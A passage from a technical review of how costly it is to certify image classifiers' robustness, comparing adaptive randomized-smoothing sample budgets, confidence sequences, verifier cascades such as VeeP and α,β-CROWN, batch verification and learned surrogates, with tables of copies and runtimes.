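| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 52 | 0.06 s |
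| 0.90 | 1.28σ | 480 | 0.5 s |
| 0.85 | 1.04σ | 24,000 | 27 s |
| 0.842 | 1.003σ | 4.3 million | 79 min |

All four images are robust at radius σ. An image with p = 0.99 needs far fewer than 100,000 copies to certify that radius, while one with p = 0.842 needs far more. With a fixed budget of 100,000, the standard procedure would typically certify the second image only to about 0.99σ.

The formula also gives the number of copies needed to show that p is below the threshold. At the same error level, this takes 22 copies for p = 0.5 and about 1,150 for p = 0.8, so clear failures are as quick to settle as clear successes.

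The same image can need far more copies at a larger radius. An image with p = 0.9 needs 56 copies for a radius of 0.5σ, 480 for σ and about 40,000 for 1.25σ.

### The error from repeated looks

A program cannot determine the right number of copies in advance, because that number depends on p, which is unknown. If the program computes the Clopper–Pearson bound after every batch and stops once the bound exceeds p₀, it will issue too many false certificates, because the bound's error probability applies only to a single test at a sample size fixed beforehand.

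The program should not certify an image whose p is exactly at the threshold. If it tests such an image after every 1,000 copies up to 100,000, the bound has 100 chances to exceed the threshold by luck. Adding up the stated 0.1% error probability for each test limits the chance of wrongly certifying the image to 10%. The true chance is lower because successive tests share most of their copies, but a normal approximation still puts it at about 1.3%, or 13 times the stated 0.1%. If the program kept sampling and testing without limit, it would eventually certify the image.

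The same rule prevents a program from extending a failed test by drawing more copies and testing again at the same level. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) points out that a program that draws 100,000 copies and narrowly misses the threshold has already used its whole error allowance.

### CertifyAdp: up to four tests

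One remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance and divide the error allowance among them, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, use it in a procedure called CertifyAdp, which takes the required radius as an input:

1. Choose the class from 100 noisy copies.
2. Draw 100 fresh copies and compute a lower bound on p with error α/4. If it reaches the threshold, certify the image.
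3. Compute an upper bound on p from the same copies. If it is below the threshold, abstain.
4. If neither bound settles the question, repeat steps 2 and 3 with 1,000 fresh copies, then 10,000, then 120,000. Abstain if the last stage fails.

Four tests, each with error α/4, have a total error of at most α. The upper bound has its own error allowance, β, because giving up on an input too early can only lose a certificate, not create a false one.

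For r = σ and α = β = 0.001, the program decides after the first 100 copies if at most 4 or at least 30 of them get another class. Otherwise, it goes on to 1,000 copies. A single test at the full error level would have allowed 5 disagreements instead of 4, so the correction makes little difference here. The last stage uses 120,000 copies to compensate for the correction, which roughly restores the largest radius that 100,000 copies could certify without it.

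Horváth and colleagues report the share of CIFAR-10 images that finished at each stage for two networks with σ = 0.25. Both networks were trained on noisy images, and one also received consistency training, which rewards a network for giving similar outputs on different noisy copies of an image. The average numbers of copies in the table are calculated from these shares and reproduce the reported savings.

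| Training | Radius | Done after 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 | After 120,000 | Average copies | Reduction in copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | σ | 75.4% | 16.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 4,906 | 20-fold |
| Consistency | σ | 84.8% | 10.8% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 2,952 | 34-fold |
| Noise only | 3σ | 48.8% | 11.6% | 29.4% | 10.2% | 16,912 | 5.9-fold |
| Consistency | 3σ | 32.4% | 8.2% | 49.4% | 10.0% | 18,816 | 5.3-fold |

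At radius σ, the 3.0% of images that reached the last stage of the noise-only test used 80% of all the copies. The formula for n implies that ten times as many copies can settle images whose p is √10, or 3.2, times closer to the threshold. If the values of p are spread evenly around the threshold, the undecided share should shrink by a factor of 3.2 at each stage. In the noise-only test it fell from 24.6% to 8.6% to 3.0%, a factor of 2.9 each time. Each stage uses about ten times as many copies per image as the one before but processes about a third as many images, so the last stage uses most of the copies.

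The savings are smaller at 3σ because even the most stable images need many copies. The threshold is 0.99865, and proving it with error α/4 takes at least 6,140 copies, even if they all get the same class. The stages with 100 and 1,000 copies can therefore only reject images. With 10,000 copies, the program can certify an image if at most 2 of them get another class.

Adding stages reduces the number of copies, but each added stage reduces it by less. On the noise-only network at radius σ, two stages of 1,000 and 110,000 copies cut the number of copies 10-fold, three stages 17-fold and four stages 20-fold.

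The 55-fold reduction in Horváth and colleagues' abstract applies to an ensemble, which averages the outputs of ten networks. Averaging makes the votes more uniform, so more images finish early. The program also skips the last five networks if the first five agree on a copy, which raised the speed-up at radius σ to 67-fold. Since the full ensemble needs ten passes per copy, this speed-up means it takes about a seventh of the time that one network of the same size needs with the fixed budget. The ensemble certified 70.4% of images, compared with 66.0% for the single consistency-trained network in the table.

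### Confidence sequences: stopping at any time

CertifyAdp can stop at only four points. An image that needs slightly more than 1,000 copies has to go through the 10,000-copy stage, which doesn't reuse copies from earlier stages. The Bonferroni correction would still be valid if it did, but reuse would save only about a tenth of the work because the stages are so far apart.

Voráček replaces the separate tests with a confidence sequence, which gives a range for p after every copy. With probability at least 1 − α, all of these ranges contain the true value at once. A program can therefore check the range after every copy and stop when it lies entirely above or below the threshold, without fixing a maximum number of copies in advance.

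One way to build a confidence sequence is to update the range only after 2, 4, 8, 16 copies and so on, allowing an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)) at the k-th update. The fractions 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … add up to 1, so the total error probability stays within α however long the program runs. At the 17th update, after 131,072 copies, the allowed error probability is α/306. This stricter level requires about 83% more copies than a single test at level α would.

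In the experiments, Voráček updates the range each time the number of copies grows by 10%. According to the sample-count formula, these updates roughly double the number of copies an image needs compared with a single test of the right size. CertifyAdp's division by four adds only 20%, but its tenfold steps can make an image use far more copies than it needs.

Another construction uses an imaginary gambler who bets against a candidate value, such as p₀. Before each copy is classified, the gambler splits all their money between a bet that it gets the chosen class and a bet that it gets another class. A winning bet on the chosen class pays 1/p₀ times the stake, and a winning bet on another class pays 1/(1 − p₀) times the stake. If p₀ is the true probability, the game is fair, and no betting strategy changes the gambler's expected wealth. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts a fair game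 with 1 unit has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α units. With α = 0.001, the program can therefore reject p₀ as soon as the gambler's wealth reaches 1,000 units.

The gambler estimates p from the copies seen so far. If H of the first t copies got the chosen class, the gambler next bets a fraction (H + ½)/(t + 1) of the money on that class. When r = σ and every copy gets the chosen class, the gambler's wealth reaches 1,000 after 55 copies. A single test planned in advance would need 40, so being able to stop at any time takes 15 more copies here.

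Voráček compared both constructions with CertifyAdp on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, using two networks trained the same way. The table gives, for each radius, the average number of copies needed to decide whether an image is robust.

| Network | Radius | CertifyAdp | Betting | Scheduled updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1,976 | 531 | 635 |
| First | 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,169 | 2,557 |
| First | 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,130 | 2,670 |
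| Second | 0.5 | 4,150 | 2,206 | 2,665 |
| Second | 1.25 | 2,266 | 1,665 | 1,674 |
| Second | 2.0 | 4,760 | 3,932 | 3,717 |

Betting needed between 1.2 and 3.7 times fewer copies than CertifyAdp. At radius 0.5, betting averaged 531 copies on one network and 2,206 on the other. A handful of images near the threshold could cause a difference of this size, because in a test of 500 images, each one that takes 100,000 copies adds 200 to the average.

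Betting reduced the running time less than it reduced the number of copies. For the first network at radius 0.5, it cut the time per image 2.6-fold, from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds, and the number of copies 3.7-fold. In a similar experiment with a different measure of perturbation size, betting used 15% fewer copies than CertifyAdp in one test but took 0.31 seconds per image, compared with CertifyAdp's 0.30.

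Voráček fills each batch of 100 with copies of several undecided images to keep the GPU busy. A system that receives one image at a time cannot do this, so it must either run smaller, less efficient batches or stop only at the end of a full batch.

Stopping rules are of little use when the budget is already small. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) examines a stopping rule for repeated queries to an AI system. At a 5% error level, the rule cannot stop before the 53rd answer even if all answers agree, so it saves nothing on a budget of 20. This is partly because the rule is loose. For a class named in advance, Voráček's betting method could prove a majority after 7 unanimous samples at the same error level.

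### Whether TSS allows for repeated looks

For rotations, Li and colleagues compute an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound after every batch, up to 40 times at each of the 556 CIFAR-10 angles. They set the error level of each bound to α/556, which accounts for the number of angles but not for the number of tests at each angle. Adding up the error over all angles and tests gives 556 × 40 × α/556 = 40α, or 4% instead of the intended 0.1%.

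However, the errors do not have to be added up across angles, because TSS issues a certificate only if every angle passes. If the image does not qualify, at least one angle has a top-class probability at or below its threshold, and a false certificate requires a false pass at that angle. With 40 tests at level α/556, the probability of such a pass is at most 0.007%. Dividing α by the number of angles therefore keeps the overall error at or below α despite the repeated tests, provided that there are at least as many angles as tests per angle.

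By the same argument, TSS could use the less strict level α/40 and still keep the total error within 0.1%. When M is three times σ, an angle would then need 7,845 unanimous copies instead of 9,794, or 31 batches instead of 39.

### A budget for finding the largest radius

CertifyAdp must be given the required radius. For users who want the largest radius a program can prove, *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents input-specific sampling, which limits how much radius an image may lose when the program uses fewer copies.

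The program first evaluates a pilot sample of 1% of the maximum number of copies, or 1,000 if the maximum is 100,000. It uses the results to compute a range for p. A table prepared in advance lists, for each value of p, the smallest number of copies whose expected radius is within a chosen limit, such as 0.10, of the radius that the maximum number would give. The program looks up both ends of the range and uses the larger number of copies. Preparing the table takes less than a second.

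Chen and colleagues tested the method on 500 ImageNet images. The full budget took 962 minutes, or 115 seconds per image. They also gave every image the same reduced budget, set to the average that input-specific sampling used.

| σ | Allowed loss | Average copies | Total time | Average radius, input-specific | Average radius, equal budgets | Largest loss, equal budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
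| 0.5 | 0.05 | 32,992 | 317 min | 0.794 | 0.770 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 22,144 | 213 min | 0.775 | 0.752 | 0.19 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 25,987 | 250 min | 0.958 | 0.917 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 19,209 | 185 min | 0.943 | 0.903 | 0.43 |

With an allowed loss of 0.10, input-specific sampling made certification 4.5 times faster at σ = 0.5 and 5.2 times faster at σ = 1.0. The largest loss that Chen and colleagues measured matched the chosen limit in every row of the table.

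Here the most stable images get the most copies, because extra copies increase their radius the most. The opposite happens with a fixed radius. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, with σ = 0.5 and an allowed loss of 0.10, an image whose pilot copies all get the same label receives about 45,000 copies. An image with p = 0.9 typically needs none beyond the pilot, because more copies would add less than 0.10 to its radius.

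Using the same number of noisy copies for every image limits the radius that can be proved for stable images. At σ = 1.0, 19,400 copies cannot prove a radius above 3.4, so certified accuracy at radius 3.5 was zero. Input-specific sampling certified 13.4% of images at that radius with slightly fewer copies on average. At radius zero, it certified 40.2% of images, compared with 41.0% for equal sampling, because it uses few copies for images with small radii.

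Users can also use the saved copies to certify larger radii. With a maximum of 500,000 copies and an allowed loss of 0.05, the method used an average of 104,037 copies at σ = 1.0, about the same as the standard budget of 100,000. It certified 13.4% of images at radius 4.0, which is impossible with a maximum of 100,000 copies.

The published algorithm is statistically flawed because it includes the pilot copies in the final bound, although they helped determine the sample size, and because it chooses the class from the same copies it uses to estimate p. The ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't account for either. The effect is probably small for most images. Using the pilot only to choose the class and the sample size would fix both problems, but would require up to 1,000 extra copies per image, about 5% of the average.

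A confidence sequence avoids the flaw because the program can keep sampling until the range for p is narrow enough. Voráček tested this on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Narrowing the range to a width of 0.02 took about 47,000 copies per image with betting and 94,900 with a version of CertifyAdp. Narrowing it to 0.01 with betting took about 200,000 copies, twice the standard fixed number of samples.

### Measurements from 2026

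Park and colleagues measured two adaptive methods as baselines for RRISE, their learned replacement for sampling. Both aimed for the largest radius using at most 10,000 copies per image. One set its budget from a pilot sample, much as Chen and colleagues do. The other checked after every 1,000 copies and stopped when it predicted that more sampling would add little to the radius. The table gives the average number of copies when the allowed relative loss in radius was 1% or 5%.

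| Dataset | Pilot, 1% | Pilot, 5% | Repeated checks, 1% | Repeated checks, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 6,378 | 2,171 | 6,429 | 1,514 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,883 | 2,373 | 7,281 | 2,758 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 5,579 | 2,358 | 7,414 | 3,038 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 5,548 | 2,355 | 7,499 | 3,159 |

With a 1% loss, the methods saved 25% to 45% of the copies, far less than CertifyAdp saves at a fixed radius. With a 5% loss, they saved 68% to 85%. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of its value with the full budget in every case. But this figure counts any correctly classified image with a radius above zero, so a moderate loss of radius would not lower it.

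These measurements also allowed a 25% chance of failure per image, a much weaker guarantee than the 0.1% in the other experiments. The method with repeated checks is inspired by Voráček's work, but it uses an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound at whatever point it stops instead of a confidence sequence, so even the 25% level does not strictly hold. Its savings are therefore weak evidence of how well confidence sequences would perform on the same task.

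### The slowest images

Early stopping lowers the average runtime but raises it for the hardest images. An image that goes through all four stages of CertifyAdp uses 131,200 copies, 31% more than in the standard procedure. At the 0.15 milliseconds per copy that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter measured on CIFAR-10, this takes 20 seconds, while an image that finishes after the first stage takes 0.03 seconds. The standard procedure, which uses a fixed number of copies, would take 15 seconds for either image.

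Confidence sequences put no upper limit on the number of copies. If p is exactly at the threshold, the program will most likely never reach a decision, so a practical system needs a cap. Images that reach the cap remain undecided.

A system with a deadline can use a low cap on the number of copies per image. If CertifyAdp stopped after the 10,000-copy stage in the noise-only test at radius σ, the average would fall from 4,906 to about 1,300 copies and the maximum from 131,200 to 11,200. At most 3.0% of images would lose a certificate. At 3σ the same cap could affect up to 10.2% of images. At 3.8σ no image could be certified, because certification would require at least 95,000 copies even if the votes were unanimous.

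## Verifiers that use the network's weights: VeeP and cascades

Enumeration and randomized smoothing only run the network on examples. A program that can read the network's weights can instead calculate limits on the output over a whole range of inputs without running each one. A single calculation can be quick, but it often proves nothing. Most of the runtime is then spent repeating the calculation with smaller ranges or tighter limits.

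### Bounding a network over a range

Suppose a tiny network takes one number c between 0 and 1 and has two hidden neurons. Like most image classifiers, it uses ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero:

h₁ = max(c, 0) and h₂ = max(c − 0.5, 0).

Let the margin between the predicted class and the only other class be m = 0.3 + h₁ − h₂. The prediction is stable if m is positive for every c.

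Interval bound propagation calculates lower and upper bounds on the value of each neuron, layer by layer. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so m is at least 0.3 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.2. This bound is too low to prove that m is always positive, although the true minimum is 0.3. The bound is loose because it combines h₁ = 0, which happens only at c = 0, with h₂ = 0.5, which happens only at c = 1.

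Splitting the range in half solves the problem. For c up to 0.5, h₂ is 0, so m is at least 0.3. For c above 0.5, h₁ is at least 0.5 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so m is again at least 0.3. The certificate takes three bound calculations, one that fails and two that succeed. Branch and bound keeps splitting the parts on which the bound fails until it has settled them all.

A tighter bound can make the split unnecessary. CROWN, a widely used method, bounds each neuron with straight-line functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. In the example, h₂ is at most 0.5c over the whole range, so m is at least 0.3 + c − 0.5c = 0.3 + 0.5c, which is never below 0.3.

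When thousands of pixels can change independently, there are too many input ranges to halve, so verifiers usually split on neurons instead. They treat the case where a ReLU neuron's input is negative separately from the case where it is positive. Only unstable neurons, whose input can have either sign within the perturbation set, need splitting. In the runtime model from *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), computing one set of bounds takes time proportional to the number of weights, but a complete proof that has to resolve s unstable neurons can need 2^s sets. Ten such neurons give 1,024 cases, and thirty give over a billion. In practice, the bounds settle most branches long before the verifier has split on every neuron.

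### VeeP: predicting the best step

Brightness, contrast and hue each vary with a single parameter, so a verifier can split that parameter's range directly. In *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022) present VeeP, a program that chooses where to split the range.

VeeP adds a layer before the network to calculate the changed image from the setting. Without this layer, the verifier would also have to consider images in which one pixel gets brighter and its neighbour does not. VeeP then covers the range with adjacent intervals and sends each one to GPUPoly, an existing program that calculates bounds on a GPU. If GPUPoly proves an interval, VeeP starts the next one where it ended. Otherwise, VeeP tries a shorter interval. If an interval of length 0.00001 fails, VeeP stops and assumes that the interval contains a setting that changes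 the prediction. That assumption may be wrong, but the certificate for the intervals already proved is still sound.

Short intervals are easy to prove, but the program needs many of them. Long ones take more time each and may fail. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen found that, for large networks or long intervals, the time for a successful proof grows roughly exponentially with the interval length δ. If a very short interval takes time t₀, covering a range of length D takes about

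(D/δ) · t₀ e^(βδ),

where β depends on the network, the image and the perturbation. The total is smallest at δ = 1/β. Intervals half as long raise it by 21%, and intervals twice as long raise it by 36%, if they can be proved at all. Intervals a tenth as long quadruple it. For small networks β is close to zero, so the best choice is the longest interval that GPUPoly can prove.

To predict which intervals GPUPoly can prove, VeeP fits a second exponential curve to the lower bound on the margin. It updates both curves from the last few steps and picks the interval that should cover the most range per second while keeping the margin positive. Some images take longer because the network scores its chosen class only slightly above another class at the current setting. The bound is then already close to zero, so the steps must be short.

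In one example with an ImageNet photograph, the target was a brightness change of 0.2. VeeP used preset sizes of 0.0001 and 0.001 for the first two steps, then predicted 0.0028 for the third. If all later steps were as long as the third, covering the range would take a little over 70 steps.

### VeeP's running times

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen ran 14 tests with 50 images each. For each image, the target range ended at the smallest change at which a grid search had found a wrong prediction, so every run included the hardest part of the range. Most runs used one GPU and had a limit of 90 minutes.

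On average, VeeP proved 96% of the target range (not 96% of the images) in 29 minutes. Two earlier ways of splitting the range, taken together, averaged 73% in 58 minutes. One is branch and bound, which starts with the whole range and halves every interval it fails to prove. The other divides the range into equal intervals short enough to prove. The table gives some of the results.

| Images and perturbation | VeeP | Halving after failures | Equal intervals |
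|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 100% in 0.5 min | 100% in 1.2 min | 98% in 4.1 min |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 100% in 7.9 min | 100% in 32 min | 89% in 61 min |
| CIFAR-10, hue | 99% in 28 min | 62% in 59 min | 77% in 49 min |
| CIFAR-10, brightness and contrast | 96% in 73 min | 49% in 145 min | 30% in 164 min |
| ImageNet, brightness | 95% in 69 min | 59% in 88 min | 59% in 83 min |
| ImageNet, hue | 78% in 41 min | 25% in 67 min | 37% in 68 min |

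The CIFAR-10 test with two settings ran on eight GPUs with a three-hour limit. Two settings take much longer than one because VeeP has to cover an area with squares instead of a line with intervals. On a fully connected MNIST network, varying contrast as well as brightness raised VeeP's average time from 1.9 to 54.5 minutes.

The time limit hides part of the difference between the methods. For ImageNet brightness, halving averaged 88 of the 90 minutes allowed, so nearly every run must have reached the limit. In a separate test without a limit, VeeP was 4.4 times faster than halving and 10.2 times faster than equal intervals. It took 1.2 times as long as a hypothetical program that always took the best next step. Better predictions could therefore save at most about a sixth of VeeP's time, and larger savings would have to come from faster or tighter bounds.

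VeeP covers every setting in a continuous range, while enumeration covers only the images whose pixels are rounded to whole brightness levels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of 0.0028 is about 0.7 of a level in an 8-bit image. The whole range of 0.2 spans 51 levels, so enumeration would need 52 forward passes and take a fraction of a second. VeeP took more than an hour on average on this network because it also covers the settings between levels, which matter only if the software does not round pixels.

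### What a cascade costs

VeeP uses the same verifier at every step. A cascade saves time by running a fast, loose verifier on every input and a slower, tighter one only on the inputs that remain undecided. If T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the average times per input at each stage, and u₁ and u₂ are the shares of all inputs still undecided after the first and second stages, the expected time per input is

T₁ + u₁T₂ + u₂T₃.

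With two stages, a fast verifier that settles a share s of the inputs saves sT₂ and costs T₁. The cascade is therefore faster than the slow verifier alone only if

s > T₁/T₂.

For a cascade to save time, a fast verifier that takes a tenth of the slow one's time must settle more than 10% of the inputs. This assumes that the undecided inputs take the slow verifier an average amount of time. If they take longer, the cascade saves less.

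In *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), Maleki, Adibi and colleagues tested a cascade on MNIST digits. The fast stage uses linear programming, which bounds each neuron with straight lines. The slow stage uses semidefinite programming, which also bounds the products of pairs of neuron values and so captures more of how neurons change together. The slow stage took about 35 minutes on a six-core processor for each of an image's nine wrong classes.

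Both test networks have a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. LP-NN was trained with a linear bound like the one in the fast stage, and Grad-NN with a semidefinite method. The attacker can change every pixel by up to the amount shown, on a scale from 0 to 1. Maleki and colleagues also attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, which follows the network's gradient towards a wrong prediction.

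| Network and pixel change | Certified by fast stage | Added by slow stage | Attack succeeded | Undecided | Slow stage alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-NN, 0.1 | 42% | 46% | 10% | 2% | 329 min | 191 min |
| Grad-NN, 0.25 | 14% | 22% | 58% | 6% | 156 min | 134 min |
| LP-NN, 0.1 | 82% | 6% | 12% | 0% | 329 min | 59 min |
| LP-NN, 0.25 | 78% | 0% | 22% | 0% | 156 min | 34 min |

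The cascade cut runtime by 82% on LP-NN at a pixel change of 0.1, but by only 42% on Grad-NN, because the linear bound works best on a network trained for it. The cascade can also certify more images than the slow stage alone, as it did on Grad-NN at 0.25 (36% versus 22%). Maleki and colleagues explain that the semidefinite solver often fails to converge, even on images that the linear stage can certify.

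These savings come from a calculation rather than from timing the whole cascade. Every cascade time in the table equals the share of images left by the fast stage multiplied by the average time of the slow stage. For Grad-NN at 0.1, that is 0.58 × 328.98 = 190.8 minutes. The calculation leaves out the time of the fast stage, which Maleki and colleagues describe as much quicker, and assumes that the remaining images take as long as the average image. They also list identical slow-stage times for both networks at every perturbation size, so the LP-NN figures may rest on measurements of Grad-NN. All the accuracies are even percentages, which would fit a sample of only 50 images.

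Running the attack before the slow stage would save more time. On LP-NN at 0.1, the fast stage left 18% of the images for the slow stage, but the attack had already broken two thirds of those. Skipping them would leave only 6% for the slow stage and cut the average from 59 to about 20 minutes. The saving would be smaller if the slow stage rejects vulnerable images quickly, since it can stop at the first wrong class it cannot rule out.

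### Adding constraints in steps

Maleki and colleagues also divided the semidefinite stage into three versions. The loosest leaves out some of the constraints that describe a ReLU neuron, the middle version restores one of them, and the full version has them all. For Grad-NN at a pixel change of 0.1, the results were:

| Version | Certified | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 42% | 104 min |
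| Middle | 88% | 152 min |
| Full | 88% | 329 min |

Running the three versions in order takes 103.6 + 0.58 × 152.4 + 0.12 × 329.0 = 231 minutes, 30% less than the full version alone. But the middle version alone certifies as many images in 152 minutes. The loosest version takes 68% as long as the middle one and settles only 42% of the images, so by the rule above it should be left out. A faster variant from Maleki and colleagues drops the full version but keeps the loosest, and takes 192 minutes.

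The largest reported savings, 66% on Grad-NN and 89.5% on LP-NN at 0.1, come from putting the linear stage before this faster variant. The corresponding average for Grad-NN with all three versions is 134 minutes, or 58% of 231. This calculation treats the images that the linear stage leaves undecided as a random sample, but a loose bound has already failed to certify them. If the loosest semidefinite version certifies the same 42% of images as the linear stage, it certifies none of the remaining ones. The average then rises to 188 minutes, only 3 minutes less than without the extra versions.

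At a pixel change of 0.25, the stepwise cascade on Grad-NN was slower than the full semidefinite verifier alone (177 minutes versus 156). The loosest version certified no images and the middle one certified 22%, so 78% went through all three versions. The two looser versions took 84 minutes per image and saved only 34 minutes.

Recent work uses cascades with much faster stages. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes one built around α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP 2026. It first drops misclassified images, then tries interval bounds, CROWN and α-CROWN, which adjusts the straight lines to tighten the bound. Only the remaining images go to branch and bound, with a limit of 400 seconds for that stage and 1,000 seconds in total. α,β-CROWN can also run an attack first. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026), this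 attack succeeded on every image known to be vulnerable in four sets of tests, so none of those images needed branch and bound.

### A few inputs take most of the time

Even with these fast early stages, some inputs take far longer than others. Ladner and colleagues report 60,000 robustness checks with α,β-CROWN, using 10,000 test images for each of six networks. Of these checks, 2,994 (5%) reached the limit of 1,000 seconds per check. In the table, the pixel change is in brightness levels out of 255, and the last column shows how much the timeouts alone add to the average time per image.

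| Images and pixel change | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Timed out | Added to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 143 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 13 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 13 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1 level | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 24 s |
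| Tiny ImageNet, 1 level | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 40 s |

The checks that timed out used about 832 hours (35 days) in total without settling any image. One timeout takes as long as 100 images that finish in 10 seconds each. The true mean is probably higher than these limited runs suggest, because the unfinished checks would have run past the limit by an unknown amount.

Timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. For changes of 2 levels on CIFAR-10, the standard network is robust on between 66.0% and 72.6% of images, and the wide one on between 60.3% and 74.6%. The wide network has lower certified accuracy but could be more robust.

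The networks tested with 8-level changes had fewer timeouts than those tested with 2-level changes, even though the perturbation set is larger. One likely reason is that the 8-level networks misclassify more than 40% of the images, and a verifier can drop a misclassified image after one forward pass. The networks were also trained for different perturbation sizes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

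For the competition, the benchmark's designers drew 60 cases from these checks: 12 that took up to 10 seconds, 12 that took 10 to 100 seconds, 18 that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN again did best, solving 38. Ladner and colleagues do not say how many of the 60,000 checks fell into each time range, so their data show the size of the slow tail but not the median runtime.

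### What makes an input slow

When a verifier times out on an input, researchers usually cannot tell whether the input is robust. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building 225 cases whose robustness they could prove mathematically. They ran five verifiers on these cases with a limit of 600 seconds, and on two existing benchmarks with a limit of 360 seconds.

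They measured several possible causes of long runtimes, including a small margin, loose interval bounds, a large share of unstable neurons and a margin that depends on many pixels. In one existing benchmark, seven images had margins that were each sensitive to the equivalent of more than 1,000 pixels, and at most two of the five verifiers could certify them. The causes interact, since a large share of unstable neurons had little effect on timeouts when the margin depended on only a few pixels.

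An input that is slow for one verifier can be fast for another. One group of 14 cases used pairs of unstable neurons that are never both inactive. A verifier that treats the neurons separately misses this connection, as interval bounds did in the example with h₁ and h₂. The verifier PyRAT solved all 14 cases in an average of 21 seconds, while Marabou solved two and averaged 508 seconds, including timeouts. In another group, built close to the point where the prediction changes, PyRAT solved 19 of 31 cases and the verifier NeuralSAT solved 27.

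These verifiers are therefore fast on a clearly robust image if an early bound certifies it, whereas enumeration must still go through its whole list. The verifiers are slow on images where the attack fails but the margin is too small, or the bounds too loose, for a quick proof.

### Verifying similar images together

All of these methods verify one image at a time. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents BaVerLy, which shares part of the work between similar images. It groups images of the same class that activate similar sets of neurons. It calculates bounds for each image separately up to a chosen layer, then tries to complete the proof for the whole group at once. If the proof fails, the solver identifies one image that may be vulnerable. BaVerLy checks that image separately and continues with the others, reusing the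 earlier results.

Grouping the images at the input layer works badly because even similar images differ by much more than the perturbation. In one test, a version that did this proved at most two images robust in 10 hours, while BaVerLy settled all 98 correctly classified images in the same set in 1.4 hours.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen compared BaVerLy with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that checks images one by one. The table shows averages per image, calculated from some of their totals for sets of 100 MNIST images.

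| Network and digit | MIPVerify | BaVerLy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hidden layers of 100 neurons, digit 1 | 14.2 min | 3.5 min | 4.1 |
| Larger convolutional network, digit 0 | 16.3 min | 4.8 min | 3.4 |
| Five hidden layers of 100 neurons, digit 2 | 5.3 min | 3.4 min | 1.5 |
| Smaller convolutional network, digit 2 | 1.1 min | 0.8 min | 1.4 |

The average speed-up over all 20 tests was 2.3. BaVerLy is also complete, so the shorter times do not come from leaving more images undecided. It more often has to check an image separately when the network is less confident about it, and at least half of the images it checked separately were vulnerable.

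With BaVerLy, the time to verify an image also depends on which other images are in the set. In tests with a very small perturbation, the average time per image was about half as long for sets of 100 as for sets of 10, and up to four times shorter for sets of 1,000. A system that has to certify each image as it arrives cannot use this saving.

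## Replacing most of the sampling with a learned estimate: RRISE and ProxC

Adaptive smoothing still estimates the top-class probability p from scratch for every image. A system that certifies many similar images could do most of the sampling once, on a stored collection, and then certify each new image in a few passes. RRISE does this by training a network to predict p, and ProxC does it by calibrating a quick test that accepts or rejects each image. Both offer a weaker guarantee than sampling each image in full.

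### Predicting the vote

Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024), in *Accelerated Smoothing*, tried the idea on CIFAR-10. They ran a base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and recorded each class's share of the votes. They trained a second network, the surrogate, to predict these shares from the clean image. To certify a new image, the program finds the class from 100 noisy copies, runs the surrogate once and multiplies that class's predicted share by 100,000. It then computes the Clopper–Pearson bound as if it had counted that many votes.

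Bhardwaj and colleagues report a speed-up of nearly 600-fold, but their certificates have no statistical guarantee because the Clopper–Pearson bound accounts for random variation in a real sample, not for errors in the surrogate's predictions. If the surrogate predicts 0.999 for an image whose true p is 0.9, the program certifies a radius of about 3.0σ instead of 1.28σ.

Park and colleagues' method, RRISE, adds a correction for such mistakes. Its surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier. In their main experiments, Park and colleagues retrain only the final part of the network, on vote shares from 10,000 noisy copies of each training image. Given a new image without added noise, the surrogate produces a class and an estimate q of that class's probability in one pass.

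### Subtracting a margin

The correction is a margin δ, which the program sets once before deployment:

1. Take held-out images from the same source as the future ones.
2. Run the surrogate on each image to get a class and q.
3. Run the base classifier on many noisy copies of the image and compute a lower bound on the true probability of that class, with error β.
4. Subtract this bound from q to get the surrogate's overestimate.
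5. Choose δ so that a share of about 1 − γ of the overestimates are no larger than δ.

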